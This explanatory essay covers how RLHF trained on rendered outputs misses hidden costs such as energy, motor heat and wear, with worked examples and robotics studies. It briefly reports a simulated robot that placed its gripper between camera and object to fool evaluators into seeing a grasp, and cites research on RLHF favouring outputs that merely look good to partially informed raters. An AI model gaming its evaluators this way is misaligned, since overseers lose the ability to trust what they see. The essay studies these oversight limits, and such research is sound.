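# Costs that raters cannot see: what happens to energy, wear and side effects when AI is trained on how its output looks

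## How judgements of appearance become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can still tell a better result from a worse one, as with a helpful answer or a natural-looking walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to modern neural networks, using people's comparisons of short clips from video games and simulated robots, and ChatGPT later made it famous. Current language models combine it with other stages of training, including instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Preference training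 mostly shapes style and other qualities that people find hard to put into numbers.

Raters judge a rendered output, which is the clip, page, log or text that the developer shows them. This output seldom includes everything that happened. For example, a clip of a walking robot shows where its feet land but not how hot its motors are. A hidden cost is something that people would count against a behaviour if they knew about it, but that the rendered output shows only weakly or not at all. Energy use, mechanical wear, security holes and harm that reaches a user weeks later can all be hidden costs. Researchers use the term partial observability for the general condition in which a judge cannot see everything that matters for the judgement.

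### From a vote to a reward

The system produces two outputs, and a rater marks the better one. The interface varies, and Lambert reproduces examples that show two chatbot answers side by side, a grid of generated pictures from which the user picks, and a single chat reply with thumbs up and down buttons. Some projects ask raters to grade how strongly they prefer an output on an eight-point scale, but usually train only on which output won.

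Next the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a single number, its score, so that the outputs raters chose tend to score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings of chess players. If A has the score r_A and B has the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

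Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, and about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. To fit the scores, the developer works backwards from the votes. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the developer infers that A should score about one point more than B. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the votes equally well, because the formula uses only the gap.

Finally the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could ever look at. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did. Left to itself, though, this step tends to find strange outputs that happen to score well, so developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from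 Human Feedback*, set out the exact solution of the penalised problem:

new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × e^(r/τ)

Here r is the output's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ = 0.5 and two outputs start out equally likely, a one-point lead multiplies the leader's odds by e², about 7.4. The system then produces the leader 88% of the time, up from 50%, although only 73 raters in 100 prefer it.

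One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. Many developers replace some of the raters with an AI judge, a model that picks the better output in a person's place, because it is far cheaper. Neither change gives the judge, human or AI, any more information. An AI judge that receives the same screenshot as a person lacks the same information, however consistent its verdicts are.

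### What the votes leave out

Write the true value of a behaviour as its visible merit minus its hidden cost, both in points of reward:

V = m − c

Visible merit, m, covers everything the rendered output shows, at the price people would put on it. The rater does not know c. At most, the rater looks at the output and forms a guess, g, of what the behaviour cost. The score that comes through in the votes is therefore

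S = m − g

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove in general that when raters see only part of what happens, RLHF favours the behaviour whose observed part leads them to expect the highest value. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, arrive at a similar structure by treating value as a weighted sum of features, where the rater can add up only the features that seem to be present.

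Suppose two behaviours render identically. Both m and g depend only on the rendered output, so the behaviours have the same S, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a probability of exactly one half of beating the other. Collecting more votes would only bring the estimate closer to 50%. Comparing each behaviour with a third output wouldn't distinguish them either, because each would beat that output equally often. If one behaviour cost 1 point and the other 100, swapping their costs would not change the votes.

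However, a reward model sometimes receives more information than the rater does. Christiano and colleagues gave theirs the agent's observations and actions, while the rater watched a clip. Such a model can distinguish two behaviours that look the same to the rater but differ in cost. The rater's comparisons of those two still give it no reason to score them differently, so it has to learn any difference from other comparisons, in which the cost had a visible effect. Sometimes those are enough to resolve the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases it remains even with unlimited comparisons and a learner that knows exactly what the raters believe.

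If a rater takes two points off every clip for probable waste, the gaps between scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities that the rater will prefer one clip to another. A guess about waste can affect a vote only if it differs between the two outputs, and it can differ only if they look different. Some developers discourage guessing altogether. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told contractors to decide only on events they witnessed in the clip.

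### Betrayed, indifferent, or traded for appearance

The effect of training on a hidden cost depends on how the output's appearance changes as the system spends more. If the system spends one more point, visible merit changes by Δm and the rater's guess of the cost changes by Δg. True value then changes by Δm − 1, but the score, which training follows, changes by Δm − Δg. The examples below are invented and all use τ = 0.5.

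An action's appearance sometimes reveals part of its cost. For example, a robot arm might carry a tray across a room, a job worth 5 points. A relaxed grip uses 1 point of energy and wear, for a true value of 4. A clenched grip uses 3, for a true value of 2, and makes the tray tremble a little. Raters correctly estimate the relaxed grip's cost at 1 and, because of the tremble, estimate the clenched grip's at 1.5. The resulting scores are 4 and 3.5, and 62% of raters prefer the relaxed grip, compared with 88% if they knew the true costs. If the two grips start out equally common, training raises the relaxed grip's share to 73%, compared with 98% under full information. Raters do penalize the clenched grip's extra energy and wear, but only by a quarter of the true amount. They can also overestimate costs, such as when a harmless rattle persuades them that something is wearing out.

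An image generator can reach the same picture in 20 passes through its network or in 80. The picture is worth 3 points, and the electricity subtracts 0.2 points for the short run and 0.8 for the long one. Raters see only the picture, so they choose each run equally often. In the penalised solution, two outputs with equal scores keep the ratio they had at the start, so if the generator took the long route 30% of the time before training, it still does afterwards. In practice, training takes a limited number of noisy steps, and every step that improves something visible also changes network weights that affect the number of passes. Electricity use can therefore drift up or down, and nothing in the reward corrects it.

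How far a model drifts during training depends on where it starts and how closely training keeps it to that point. Lambert reports evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find, among the solutions that score well, those closest to the original model. This is somewhat reassuring for a language model that was efficient to begin with. It doesn't help if the starting model was already wasteful, or if a robot controller starts from random settings and so has no sensible behaviour to stay near.

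**The system learns to accept hidden costs for a better appearance.** Suppose a machine irons shirts, and raters judge a photograph of each finished shirt. A moderate iron gives a result worth 4 points and does 0.5 points of damage to the fabric. A very hot iron gives a crisper shirt, worth 5 points, but does 2.5 points of damage, which shows after a dozen washes. After subtracting the damage, the shirts are worth 3.5 and 2.5 points. The photographs don't show the damage, so raters assume it is 0.5 points for both shirts and score them 3.5 and 4.5. As a result, 73% of raters prefer the shirt that will wear out sooner. If the machine starts by using each setting equally often, training raises the share of shirts ironed very hot to 88%. Training with informed raters would have lowered it to 12%.

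The hot iron makes shirts crisper, which people like, but it adds one point of merit for two points of damage, so Δm, the merit gained per point of cost, is 0.5. In general, training pushes a cost up whenever Δm exceeds Δg, the rise in the raters' guess per point of actual cost. This does harm when Δm is also below 1, because the visible gain is then worth less than the cost. When Δm is above 1, the cost is worthwhile and informed raters would approve of it. Training can push a cost up even without a gain in merit. If a costly behaviour makes the cost look lower, as a stiffly held joint may look effortless on film, Δg is negative and the score rises through the guess alone.

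This arithmetic assumes that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, which is only approximately true. Lambert lists known biases towards long answers, certain formatting and whatever comes first in a reply. Lang and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call false in practice but optimistic, and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the direction in which training pushes the model depends only on raters tending to choose what looks better to them.

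### Faults that resemble hidden costs

Careless raters also produce bad labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which would turn a 73% preference into 71%. Liu and colleagues describe a finer version in which a reliability number, β, multiplies the gap between scores, so that less reliable raters choose more randomly. With a low enough β, raters who saw every cost could still produce the 62% in the tray example. But this kind of carelessness shrinks all gaps in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same and enough votes will recover it. A hidden cost distorts only some gaps. In the shirt example it reverses the ranking, and more votes only make the wrong ranking more certain. Asking raters to look harder at the photograph would not help either, because the photograph does not show the cost.

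Disagreement among raters is a separate problem from hidden costs. People want different things from the same visible output, and averaging their votes can produce a reward that suits few of them. Liu and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset for studying such differences that contains conversations with language models from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. They also point to reward models that developers fit to particular groups or individuals. Hidden costs can mislead raters even when they agree, since all of them could prefer the hot iron and then change their minds on learning what it does to the fabric. The two problems overlap when some raters are better than others at guessing hidden costs. A mechanic, for example, may notice the trembling tray and mark it down more heavily than a layperson with the same values.

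The reward model can also be wrong even when the labels are good. It learns from a limited set of comparisons and then scores outputs unlike any of them, and training steers the system towards whatever it overrates. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model raised their scores. Any rater can see that such text is bad, so new comparisons correct the fault, and Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training for this reason. Another common defence is to average several reward models, which reduces the effect of errors peculiar to one model. When raters cannot see a cost, the reward model may match their judgements perfectly and still be wrong. New comparisons then repeat the raters' mistake, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the models learned from the same labels.

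The boundary of the definition is less clear than these contrasts suggest. Lang and Forré distinguish a rater who cannot see the whole behaviour from one who sees it but lacks the competence to judge it, such as a reader who has a full mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. A security hole in a thousand lines of code falls somewhere between the two, because the rater could open the file but will not find the hole with only five minutes for each comparison.

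A cost that raters cannot see may be plain to others. The operator of the tray-carrying arm pays for its electricity and replaces its gears, and the owner of the shirts finds out what the iron did to them. Often a machine also has a figure for the cost. In the 2017 robot experiments, the simulator computed the torque at every joint at every moment, but the raters saw only a clip one or two seconds long.

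## Simulated robots trained from short video clips

The 2017 experiments that brought RLHF to modern neural networks contain an early example of something raters could not see. Christiano and colleagues set eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots included a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a running "cheetah" and an arm that reaches for a dot. The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of benchmarks, and each came with a reward function that its designers had written by hand. Christiano and colleagues hid that function from the learning system, trained the robots on people's choices between video clips, and then used the function to score the results.

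Clips in the robot tasks lasted 1.5 seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two. After 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched others that had trained directly on the reward function. Other robots learned from a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward. Human choices ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the ant, where they were clearly more useful. The ant instructions asked contractors to prefer a robot that stood upright, which is easy to see in a clip and helped the ant learn. The evidence is limited because each task had only one run with human raters, compared with five for each of the other methods. Because time was short, an author rated the clips of the cheetah and the reaching arm instead of contractors.

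### The missing torque penalty

Gym's reward functions for these tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces that motors apply to joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because, as they explain in an appendix, "torques are not directly visible to a human supervisor", so the penalised rewards represented people's preferences poorly. The rule that contractors should judge only "events you actually witness in the clip" followed the same logic. For the cheetah, the only criterion was moving to the right as fast as possible.

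Leaving the penalty out of the final score made sense because the experiment was meant to test whether comparisons could replace a reward function. With the penalty included, the robots would have lost points for effort that no rater could have taught them to avoid. But without it, no part of the score measured how hard the motors were working.

The explanation leaves open whether people want robots to use less torque, and perhaps they don't. A simulated motor never wears out, and a person who asks for a fast cheetah may be happy with one that strains. In that case the penalty was the benchmark designers' own addition, and removing it brought the reward closer to what people wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, offers a small piece of evidence for this. It includes a reward function that the team wrote by hand to make the hopper do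 backflips. One term multiplies each motor command by the speed of its joint, which gives roughly the mechanical power the motor delivers. The function rewards a backward roll more when this power is higher, so whoever wrote it was not trying to save energy.

The torque penalty was removed because raters can't see torque, but they might still mind it. People usually mind when they have to pay for the electricity or when the motors overheat, as happens on real robots. If the raters would have minded too, torque was a hidden cost, and removing the penalty made the score match their votes but moved it further from what they wanted.

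The published scores are consistent with raters not caring about torque, and also with raters caring but being unable to see it. Christiano and colleagues scored every robot on the reward without the torque penalty, including the robots trained directly on the reward, so a cheetah got the same score whether it ran easily or strained at every step. Torque readings alone wouldn't settle the question either, because training on raters' votes should produce the same robots, some of them straining, in either case. To find out which explanation is true, someone would have to show raters the torque, explain what it does to a machine, and see whether their choices change. Indifference is plausible for a simulated robot, but much less so for one that somebody has to power and repair.

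### Two gaits at the same speed

The cheetah task shows how much the penalty was worth. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the task in Gym's successor library, the original reward at each step is

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

Speed is in metres per second. Each a is the command to one of six motors and ranges from −1 (full torque in one direction) to 1 (full torque in the other). The cheetah receives 20 sets of commands a second, so a 1.5-second clip covers 30 steps.

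Two invented gaits both reach 5 metres per second. The smooth gait runs each of the six motors at 0.3 of its limit. Its squared commands add up to 6 × 0.09 = 0.54, so it loses 0.054 points per step. The saturated gait always runs every motor at its limit and changes only the direction. Its squared commands add up to 6, so it loses 0.6 points per step. The table adds a third gait, also saturated but slightly faster.

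| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Original reward per step | Original reward per clip | Viewer's choice against the smooth gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 5.0 | 4.946 | 148.4 | – |
| Saturated | 5.0 | 4.400 | 132.0 | Tie |
| Saturated, faster | 5.3 | 4.700 | 141.0 | Prefers the saturated gait |

A program that applied the original reward would choose the smooth gait over the other two. A viewer who follows the instructions has no reason to choose between the two gaits of equal speed, but should prefer the faster saturated gait if they notice that it covers an extra 45 centimetres during the clip. Saturating the motors increases the original reward only if it adds more than 0.546 metres per second, while any visible gain in speed is enough for the viewer to prefer it.

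The original penalty was fairly lenient, because a saturated cheetah running at 5.6 metres per second would outscore the smooth one even with the penalty in place. Gymnasium describes the penalty only as a way to discourage actions that are too large, and its weight of 0.1 is not an estimate of what energy or repairs cost.

The two gaits probably wouldn't look identical, because very different torques seldom produce the same motion, but the visible difference can be small. A motor that keeps reversing at full torque partly cancels its own effect, and two planted feet can push hard against each other without moving. An attentive rater might notice a slight shake, but the cheetah instructions mentioned only speed, so the rater had no reason to take it into account.

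Saturated motors are also a common result of training. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why with a result from optimal control theory. Let k be the future reward that one more unit of a motor command would bring at a given moment. Without a penalty, the best command is the one that maximises k × a. This is always 1 or −1 unless k is exactly zero, so a tiny advantage justifies full torque. With the cheetah's penalty, the best command maximises

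k × a − 0.1 × a²

which gives a = 5k, up to the motor's limit. If k is 0.02, the best command is 0.1 with the penalty and 1 without it.

To test how far this carries over to trained agents, Seyde and colleagues restricted agents to the two extreme commands for each motor. On most of the simulated tasks, these agents did about as well as agents that could choose anything in between. The unrestricted agents often chose the extremes anyway, especially on a walking task and a four-legged running task, but did so less when large commands were penalized. Seyde and colleagues contrast these benchmarks with real hardware, where energy and maintenance influence the choice of controller. Their agents trained on hand-written rewards, with different learning algorithms from the ones Christiano and colleagues used. Still, the theory and the experiments both suggest that removing the penalty made the 2017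 robots drive their motors harder, though Christiano and colleagues published no torque readings that would confirm it.

### Motor commands as an input to the reward model

The 2017 reward model received the motor commands, so it could have represented a torque penalty, but the votes contained no direct signal for one. If the faster clips also tended to have larger commands, the model could even have fitted the votes partly by rewarding large commands rather than penalizing them.

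In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a mistake of this kind in one of their simulated tasks, where a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model put too much weight on two of the motor commands, and the robot trained on it swung the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

The failure in Tien and colleagues' version of the reaching task is more surprising, because the labels did contain information about torque. A program produced them from a true reward that combined distance to the target with a penalty on large torque commands. The reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted 96.6% of new choices correctly. But the arm trained on it folded up and spun very fast. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Tien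 and colleagues trace part of the failure to inputs such as joint speeds, which have no effect on the true reward but happened to vary with it in the training clips. Removing those inputs improved performance drastically.

To learn a torque penalty, a reward model needs comparisons that separate the effect of torque from the effects of factors that usually accompany it, such as speed. Raters who watch clips can't reliably provide these comparisons.

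### Asking raters to judge energy from video

Some later researchers put energy back into the task through the instructions. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, designed a reward model that can give some moments of a clip more weight than others. They labelled the training clips themselves, watching three-second videos. The goal in their instructions for the hopper and the walker is to move as far to the right as possible "while minimizing energy costs". Elsewhere in the paper, they define the energy cost as the size of the motor commands, which a video doesn't show. Under the rest of the instructions, the rater marks down unsteady landings and abnormal walking, and settles close calls by distance.

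In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave nearly the same goal to about 100 paid workers, none of whom had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers made 2,000 comparisons of roughly four-second clips for each of nine sets of walker, hopper and cheetah recordings. Under the rules given after the goal, a robot that moves normally beats one that is about to fall. If both move normally, the one that travels further wins. If neither moves normally, the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further wins. If these rules don't decide it, the worker may call a tie.

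The instructions include energy in the goal but give it no weight in the decision. They don't explain how to recognise energy use or how much distance to give up for it. When two robots are both steady, energy would be the natural thing to compare next, but the worker has to choose by distance. With the invented gaits above, the worker would have to choose the saturated cheetah at 5.3 metres per second over the smooth one at 5.

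The quality checks could not have made up for this. Yuan and colleagues showed the workers five examples that experts had labelled and explained, and discarded work that agreed too rarely with expert answers. In a simulated driving task, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98%. That is good evidence that workers applied the rules as intended, but the rules for the walking and running robots did not measure energy, so a worker who marked down a fast, steady robot because it seemed to be straining would have looked unreliable.

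The labels can still contain some information about energy use, because some waste is visible. A robot that flails, slips or stumbles probably wastes a lot of energy, and raters are instructed to penalise all three. Such clips are common because the recordings mix skilled controllers with half-trained ones, so a reward model could learn from them to penalise gross waste. Two steady gaits are harder to compare, since a rater can judge only by rhythm and posture.

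People are poor at judging energy use from video, even with human runners. The Outside magazine article *Don’t Judge a Runner’s Efficiency by Their Stride* describes an experiment by Robbie Cochrum's team at Tennessee State University. They sent 121 running coaches one-minute videos of five people running at the same speed and asked for a ranking from most to least economical. The least economical runner used about 23% more oxygen than the most economical. Only 6% of the coaches put three runners in the right place, and another 12% got two right. A random ranking would get exactly three right 8% of the time and exactly two right 17% of the time. More experienced coaches did no better. The coaches had looked at sensible things, such as stride length, vertical bounce and how the foot landed.

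Comparing two clips is easier than ranking five, and the robot recordings cover a much wider range of skill. Outside also mentions an older, unpublished dissertation in which coaches could tell that trained runners were more economical than cyclists, so large differences may be visible. But the coaches in Cochrum's experiment were specialists, and they had at least fifteen times as much footage per runner as the robot raters had per clip. Non-specialists probably could not rank steady robot gaits by energy use from four seconds of video.

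### How well the labels match real energy use

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues reports how often raters chose the robot that used less energy. Both teams score the trained robots by the benchmark reward, which combines forward speed and a penalty on large commands in a single number. A high score is therefore weak evidence of low energy use, since in the cheetah example a saturated gait could make up for its whole penalty by running 0.6 metres per second faster.

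The closest thing to a test is Kim and colleagues' comparison of their own labels with those of a program that applied the benchmark reward. The two sets of labels often differed on every task. They attribute this to the program's failure to account for context, such as a robot falling down in one of their examples. Energy may also explain some of the disagreement, but an overall rate can't show how much.

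The same ambiguity affects a later result from acrobatic drone flight. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a human annotator's choices matched the ranking from a hand-written reward in 60.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, while chance would give about 50%. The paper attributes the low agreement to the reward, suggesting that it missed qualities an observer values. This is a good argument because the drone trained on the human labels did perform the manoeuvre, in simulation and in reality. But agreement can also be low because the reward includes something the observer can't see, and only a separate measurement of that quantity could distinguish the two explanations.

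Other researchers avoid the difficulty by replacing human raters with programs. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses programs that score each hopper or walker recording for energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. They weigh the three differently to imitate people with different tastes, and the study changes 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. This is a reasonable way to study disagreement among raters, but the programs compute their scores from the full recording of the robot's movement. A method that learns energy efficiency from them may not learn it from people who watch a video.

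A direct check would take little work. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* documents a version of the cheetah task that returns the reward for running and the penalty for motor commands as two separate numbers. Anyone with a cheetah trained on video labels could run it there and compare its motor penalty with that of a cheetah trained on the original reward. Yuan and colleagues did something similar for their simulated cars, reporting speed separately from a discomfort figure based on jerk, or how abruptly the car's acceleration changes. On average, the cars trained on human labels were slightly slower and rode slightly more smoothly than those trained on a hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues reported no such breakdown for the walking and running robots.

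### A hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI describes another case from the 2017 research, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the evaluators to have grasped it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This is false success, a different problem from a hidden cost. The evaluators believed the robot had done the job when it hadn't, so they overestimated the visible merit, m. With the saturated cheetah, raters are right about m, because the robot runs as fast as it appears to, but they know nothing about the cost, c.

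The false grasp is easier to catch than the cheetah's saturated motors. A second camera would have exposed it, and so would the first attempt to move the object. But a person or an AI judge watching video of the cheetah couldn't learn its motor torques from any angle. Using the robot wouldn't reveal the problem right away either, because it would keep running until its battery ran out or a motor overheated.

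## Walking robots that overheat

A walking robot's motors can overheat and force it to shut down long before its battery is empty. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this effect on the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that weighs about 16 kg. They put a 5 kg load on its back and commanded it to walk at 1 metre per second. With a learned baseline controller, the robot shut down from motor heat after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With a controller they had trained with a penalty for heat, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold of about 86 °C.

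Each figure comes from a single walk, but the gap is very large, even though the baseline walked in a cooler room (22 °C against 26 °C). On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, this time without a load, the baseline lasted 111 minutes and the heat-trained controller lasted 193.

Human raters had no part in training either controller, so the experiment is not evidence of an effect of RLHF. The baseline learned from an engineered reward, copied from the published DreamWaQ method, that already contained two penalties related to mechanical power. The experiment does show how much an omitted cost can matter on real hardware.

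The power penalties did not capture the heating because mechanical power depends on joint speed as well as torque. A motor that holds a bent knee against the robot's weight produces a lot of torque but hardly moves, so it heats up while doing little mechanical work. The baseline controller walked in a crouch, while the heat-trained one walked upright on straighter legs, which need less torque at the knee.

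The crouch also wasted energy. The baseline drew 244 watts and the other controller 142, which gives a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 1.24 against 0.71. At 244 watts the same battery would have lasted about 100 minutes, but the baseline stopped with roughly four fifths of its charge left, so energy use alone doesn't explain the early shutdown.

### Why a clip cannot show the heat

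Most of the heat comes from current in the motor's windings and grows with the square of the torque. The temperature climbs slowly. The baseline's hottest motor warmed by about 64 °C in 19 minutes, which averages less than a tenth of a degree over a 1.5-second clip, the length used in the 2017 experiments. Printing the temperature on the clip would hardly help raters, because early in a walk a motor that will overheat is about as cool as one that won't.

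The robot also stops as soon as any one motor gets too hot, so how the work is divided between the motors matters as well as the total. Suppose a robot has two identical motors in a room at 25 °C. Each produces 0.5 × torque² watts of heat, and each watt raises that motor's steady temperature by 3 °C. The three invented gaits below do the same mechanical work, so their energy use differs only in the heat produced.

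| Gait | Torques (N·m) | Heat in each motor (W) | Total heat (W) | Settling temperatures (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 and 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| Uneven | 7 and 1 | 24.5 and 0.5 | 25 | 98.5 and 26.5 |
| Even but wasteful | 6 and 6 | 18 and 18 | 36 | 79 and 79 |

The first two gaits use exactly the same energy, but with a shutdown threshold of 86 °C only the even one is safe. If the motors take 20 minutes to cover 63% of the way to their settling temperature, the hot motor's temperature after t minutes is

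T = 98.5 − 73.5 × e^(−t/20)

With the uneven gait, the temperature rises by only 0.09 °C in the first 1.5 seconds but reaches 86 °C after about 35 minutes. The wasteful gait produces 44% more heat but can continue until the battery is empty. A penalty on total energy would therefore favour the uneven gait, which is the wrong choice for anyone who needs the robot to walk for an hour.

The Go2-W, a version of the robot with wheels for feet, also overheated. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) drove it at 1 metre per second in 28 °C weather. With the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With their own learned controller, the temperature levelled off at around 60 °C. Their controller reduced the average squared torque in the hip motors from 20.5 to 7.8,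 but raised the total across the hip, thigh, calf and wheel motors by 15%, from 40.3 to 46.3. These are estimates from the motors' own electronics. The thigh motors worked nearly as hard as the hip motors had before but stayed cool, probably because the hip motors sit inside the body, where heat escapes less easily.

A clip can contain clues to overheating. Under the manufacturer's controller, the Go2-W's legs slowly splayed outwards as it rolled, and the Go2 baseline visibly crouched. A roboticist might recognise either as a strain on the motors. Raters might even prefer the upright Go2 for its posture alone, and so favour the cooler gait by luck. The Go2-W could easily mislead them, however, because it overheated under the controller that kept its wheels on the ground and ran cooler under the one that lifted its feet about twice a second. A layperson would probably guess that lifting the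 feet strained the motors more.

### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

One remedy is better cooling. A humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, but liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power use. Ségas and colleagues changed the training reward instead.

Penalising a motor's current temperature gives only a weak training signal, because a practice episode lasts only seconds. The researchers calculated that an extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. If the robot kept walking the same way, though, those 10 watts would raise the temperature at which the motor settles by roughly 20 °C. They therefore penalised this settling temperature, which they could predict from one cycle of the gait.

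The prediction requires a model of how the robot heats and cools. Common robot simulators compute motion and forces, but *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) points out that they omit power consumption and stepping noise or model them inaccurately. So Ségas and colleagues recorded a real Go2 in two runs of more than four hours each, one with a 5 kg load and one without. The robot walked at various speeds, stood in various stances and rested.

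Their model treats the robot as 13 connected parts, the 12 leg motors and the body, which pass heat to one another and to the air. Temperature readings alone can't determine all of its parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and rate of heat transfer would leave the temperatures unchanged. Ségas and colleagues therefore also measured the electrical power, which shows how many watts the robot turns into heat. When they fitted the model to temperatures alone, it gave an idle power of 18 watts, compared with a measured 44.

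They checked the full model on 21 other recordings, which included a second robot, other controllers and loads of up to 10 kg. Its typical error averaged less than 1 °C across the motors. The error for the hottest motor stayed within 1.65 °C in every recording. Nine of these recordings had helped them choose the model's structure, but the error was also just under 1 °C on the other twelve.

During training, the program averages each motor's squared torque and speed over about a second. It then solves 13 linear equations for the temperatures at which every part loses heat as fast as it gains it. This takes microseconds, so the program can do it at every step. It rescales each motor's settling temperature T to

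x = max(0, (T − 40) / 40)

which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C. The penalty is

0.2 × ((x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20)

The twentieth power makes the hottest motors dominate the penalty. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 50 °C, the penalty is about 0.18. If all twelve are heading for 52.5 °C, the same average, it is 0.06. The robot can reduce its penalty by spreading the load, even if the total heat stays the same.

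The model also includes cooling from air flowing past the moving robot. It calculates this cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed, because otherwise the robot could have lowered its penalty by running faster than commanded.

Ségas and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy. They trained a version of the baseline with an extra penalty on squared torque, as large as they could make it while the robot still learned to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5 kg load and a 30 °C room, the original baseline's hottest motor was heading for 131 °C on average. The torque penalty brought this down to 80 °C, and the thermal reward to 72 °C. So a term much like the one that Christiano and colleagues removed from their benchmarks achieved about 86% of the thermal reward's improvement.

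The last eight degrees could still matter, because the loaded gait ran 4.6 °C hotter on the real robot than in simulation, and a similar gap would put the torque-penalised gait within two degrees of shutdown. Ségas and colleagues didn't report an endurance test of that gait on hardware. But the thermal reward increased the error in following commanded speeds on stairs by 18–19%, or 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second.

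In earlier work on a smaller robot, the Unitree A1, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the controller the motor temperatures as an input (*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*). They penalised the controller when motors near their temperature limit heated up further, and started many practice episodes with the motors already hot so that the penalty would apply. With a 3 kg load, the robot walked for about 27 minutes, compared with 7 for a controller trained without this penalty. The rest of the reward had no torque or power term.

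A controller that always avoids heat can be needlessly cautious when the motors are cool. To avoid this, Wan, Lin and colleagues first trained an ordinary walking controller, then a second one that adds corrections to the first one's commands (*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, 2026). The second controller's reward discourages corrections while the motors are cool, and its heat penalty grows steeply above about 50 °C. With the corrections, an A1 robot carrying a 3 kg load walked over mixed terrain for more than 13 minutes, compared with about 5 without them.

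### When movement is trained to look right

The walking controllers above were trained to follow commands. Disney's robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, is closer to being trained on its looks (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *Olaf*). Its reward mainly measures how closely the robot follows movements that artists have animated. A formula calculates this, so there are no raters here either, but the purpose is to make the robot look like the character.

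The robot Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors under a costume. In one test it looked up and slowly turned its head from side to side. Without a thermal reward, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and Müller and colleagues stopped the test to protect the motor. With a thermal reward, the motor warmed much more slowly, though the robot followed the animation almost as closely.

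As the motor approached its 80 °C limit, the robot followed the animation less closely because the controller brought the head closer to horizontal, which takes less torque to hold. After an hour of the same motion, the motor had settled at 77 °C and the joints were off by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. Müller and colleagues saw no noticeable harm to Olaf's performances in longer deployments, so the thermal reward seems to have had very little effect on how the robot looked.

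Efficient gaits can also look natural. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated A1 robots without examples of animal movement. The reward was for moving at a target speed and staying upright, minus a penalty for mechanical power. The robots learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce, a gait similar to a gallop, at 1.5. The real robot had the same footfall patterns. After adjusting for leg length, Fu and colleagues found that its speeds in the three gaits were close to those at which sheep change gait.

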